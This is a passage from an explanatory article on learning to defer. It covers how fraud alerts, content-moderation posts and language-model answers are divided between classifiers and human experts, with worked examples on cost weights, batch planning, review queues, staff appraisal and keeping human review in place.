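where λ_j is a price on expert j's time. In the example above, suppose A's time has a price of 0.15 and B's is free. A's values fall to 0.80 and 0.75, so B gets the first alert, by 0.90 to 0.80, and A gets the second, by 0.75 to 0.60. Any price between 0.05 and 0.30 gives the same plan.

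Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust them after every case. An expert's price rises when they take a case and falls, though never below zero, when someone else does. With the paper's settings and a target share of 20%, the rise is 0.40 and the fall is 0.10, both large compared with the usual differences between experts. In a test with two classifiers as the experts, planning 100 cases at a time gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one by one. Errors rose again with very large batches, because the system learned from the results only after each batch.

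When each expert must take a fixed share of the cases, knowing who is better overall doesn't help. Suppose two analysts must each take half of the alerts, and one is right on 90% of every kind of alert and the other on 70%. The team will get 80% right on average however the bank divides the alerts. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that a learned rule that uses only overall accuracy does no better in the long run than random assignment. The gain has to come from differences between experts that vary from case to case. Wu and colleagues found such gains on all their datasets, including one that paired a person with a neural network on the distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H.

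### Cost weights in a batch

The cost-weighted models described earlier give a missed fraud a weight of 1 and a false alarm a weight of 0.057. Their output, v, is the share of the total weight that falls on cases the analyst gets right. This is enough to choose between analysts for a single alert, but comparing alerts also requires knowing each alert's weight.

If an alert has a probability p of being fraudulent, its average weight is

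W = p + 0.057 × (1 − p).

The analyst gets a share v of that weight right, so the expected cost of sending them the alert is

W × (1 − v).

W is about 0.53 for an alert with a fraud probability of 0.5 and about 0.08 for one with a probability of 0.02. Raising v by 0.10 therefore saves about seven times as much on the first alert as on the second.

Suppose A and B can again take one alert each, with these weighted probabilities:

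| | Fraud probability 0.5 | Fraud probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Analyst B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Sending A the low-risk alert gives the higher total of weighted probabilities, 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 against 1.40, but it is also expected to miss more frauds. The expected number missed is 0.53 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.17 under that plan and 0.53 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.14 under the other.

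The batch formula of Alves and colleagues adds up the probabilities without the factor W. It follows from their equations that the formula can choose the more expensive plan when it uses cost-weighted models. They don't discuss this, so it is unclear how much it affected their results. The remedy is to minimise the sum of W × (1 − v) instead. This doesn't require another model, because W can be calculated from s, the weighted classifier's output for fraud:

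W = 0.057 / (1 − 0.943 × s).

In their earlier work on FiFAR, Alves and colleagues avoided the problem by having the human expertise model predict each analyst's chance of a false alarm and of a missed fraud separately. The expected cost is then the chance of a false alarm times its relative cost, plus the chance of a missed fraud. A bank using this version can also change the cost ratio without retraining the model.

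### Errors that change the assignment

Suppose the classifier has a 0.84 chance of being right on an alert and two analysts have 0.80 and 0.72. If the human expertise model rates both analysts 0.06 too high, it outputs 0.86 and 0.78. It still ranks the analysts correctly, but the better one now scores higher than the classifier, so the alert goes to that analyst when it should have stayed with the classifier. Over 100 such alerts, this adds four errors on average. If the model rates analysts too low, the classifier keeps alerts that they would handle better.

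Fixed shares make some of these errors harmless. If the model overrates one analyst by 0.06 on every alert, the predicted total rises by 0.06 × H_j for every permitted plan, so the best plan stays the same. With upper limits instead, the overrated analyst may get too many alerts. Errors that vary between alerts can do harm with either fixed shares or upper limits. For example, if the model overrates all analysts on money-laundering alerts, the plan will assign them too many of those alerts and leave too little time for others.

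Choosing the highest estimate also tends to select people the model has overrated. Suppose nine analysts each have a 0.80 chance of being right on an alert, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.87, so the alert will often go to an analyst even if a classifier has a 0.85 chance of being right. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards the team's average.

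The FiFAR results reported earlier came from joint planning. Alves and colleagues also tried assigning alerts one at a time with the same human expertise model. The table compares the costs, again in missed frauds:

| Analysts available | One alert at a time | Whole batch at once |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 758 | 737 |
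| Unfair | 712 | 682 |

Joint planning cost less for four of the five teams but more for standard analysts. For standard analysts and the full team, random assignment beat both methods. A solver finds the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be a poor plan if the predictions are poor.

Joint planning was somewhat fairer to older applicants. With the full team and random assignment, the lower of the two age groups' false-alarm rates was 29% of the higher one. Joint planning raised this to 36%, where 100% would mean equal rates. Alves and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model having learned that analysts wrongly refuse older applicants more often.

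### Congested experts

A daily limit doesn't account for how long cases wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media platforms, where the volume of posts and the number of reviewers both fluctuate. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. A fixed threshold for sending posts to review creates long queues at busy times and leaves reviewers with too little to do at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post for review only if they expect leaving it to the software to do more harm than delaying other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

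*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule for a language model whose answers an expert can check. In its main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each question in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. Suppose no more questions are coming and b questions are already waiting. Sending one more to the expert then costs

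0.25 + 0.03 × [(b + 1)/0.35 − 1].

The part in square brackets is the average number of rounds the new question will wait, not counting the current one. With an empty queue, the total is 0.31, so the question should go to the expert if the language model has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. With four questions waiting, the total is 0.65. If more questions are on the way, the total is higher because this question will delay them too.

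This rule assumes that the expert is always right. With a human expertise model, a system could instead use the difference between the expert's and the language model's chances of being right. If these are 0.90 and 0.60, a review raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.30, which is less than the 0.31 needed to justify a review even when the queue is empty.

A system learns whether the language model was right only when its answers are reviewed. If the system overrates the model, it gets too few reviews to correct its estimate, just as the analyst's recovery went unseen. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of the language model's accuracy and raises it as evidence accumulates. On medical exam questions, trusting the language model's own confidence lost 20 to 65 times as much, relative to the best possible policy, as the best learning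 method did.

A long queue may also change how people work. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which congestion makes reviewers' time more valuable, so they become more selective about which AI outputs they check. If real reviewers do this, their accuracy will depend on the length of the queue, and a human expertise model trained on quiet weeks will overestimate their accuracy in busy ones. Adding queue length as a feature might help, provided the records cover both quiet and busy weeks.

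Batch planning also ignores fatigue. The method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, accounts for it, and also keeps the total workload between a lower and an upper limit. But they tested it on simulated experts who never recover within a session, so the system couldn't learn the value of a break.

### Effects on staff

Analysts who get the hardest cases can look worse than less skilled colleagues, even when the work is divided in the best way for the team. Suppose a bank has 100 easy alerts and 100 hard ones, and two analysts who take 100 each. The senior analyst is right on 97% of easy alerts and 80% of hard ones, and the junior analyst on 95% and 60%. If the bank divides the alerts at random, the team gets 166 right on average, with the senior analyst at 88.5% and the junior analyst at 77.5%. The best plan sends all the hard alerts to the senior analyst. The team then gets 175 right,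 but the senior analyst scores 80% and the junior analyst 95%.

Alves and colleagues propose giving everyone some randomly chosen cases as a safeguard, but each person needs a fair number of them. With 20 random alerts each, the difference between these two analysts' scores would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, about as large as the true difference of 11 points. With 200 each, the standard error would be about 4 points.

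A bank could also compare each analyst with what an average colleague would score on the same alerts. In this example, the two analysts would average 70% on the hard alerts and 96% on the easy ones, so the senior analyst is 10 points above average and the junior analyst is 1 point below. This comparison uses all of an analyst's answers, but it is fair only if the recorded features show which alerts are hard.

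*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could use records of a person's correctness over time to monitor them. A system that tracks fatigue, for example, might record someone's mistakes hour by hour. The paper recommends using such records only to decide who gets which case. This conflicts with Alves and colleagues' proposal to assign some cases at random, partly so that employers can evaluate people fairly. To keep appraisals separate from case assignment, a bank could appraise analysts only on the random cases and withhold the other records from managers. Even then, if an analyst suddenly gets fewer alerts, both the analyst and their manager may guess that the model now rates the analyst lower.

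### Less human review

When the model lowers its estimate of an expert, the classifier takes over more cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* points out that this reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is wrong. In the earlier example of the analyst who had a bad night, the classifier kept alerts that the analyst would have handled better the next day.

The study says that experts should be able to override the system. But analysts may never see the alerts that the classifier handles alone, and they can't override decisions they don't see. For this safeguard to work, the bank would have to show analysts those alerts and give them time to look, which would use up some of the time the system was meant to save.

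Another option is to guarantee people a minimum share of the cases, as Zhang and colleagues do with their lower workload limit. This keeps people involved, but the model's predictions still determine which cases they see. If the model underestimates their accuracy only on laundering alerts, they can receive their full share without ever seeing a laundering alert. To prevent this, the bank could set a minimum for each kind of alert or assign people some alerts at random.
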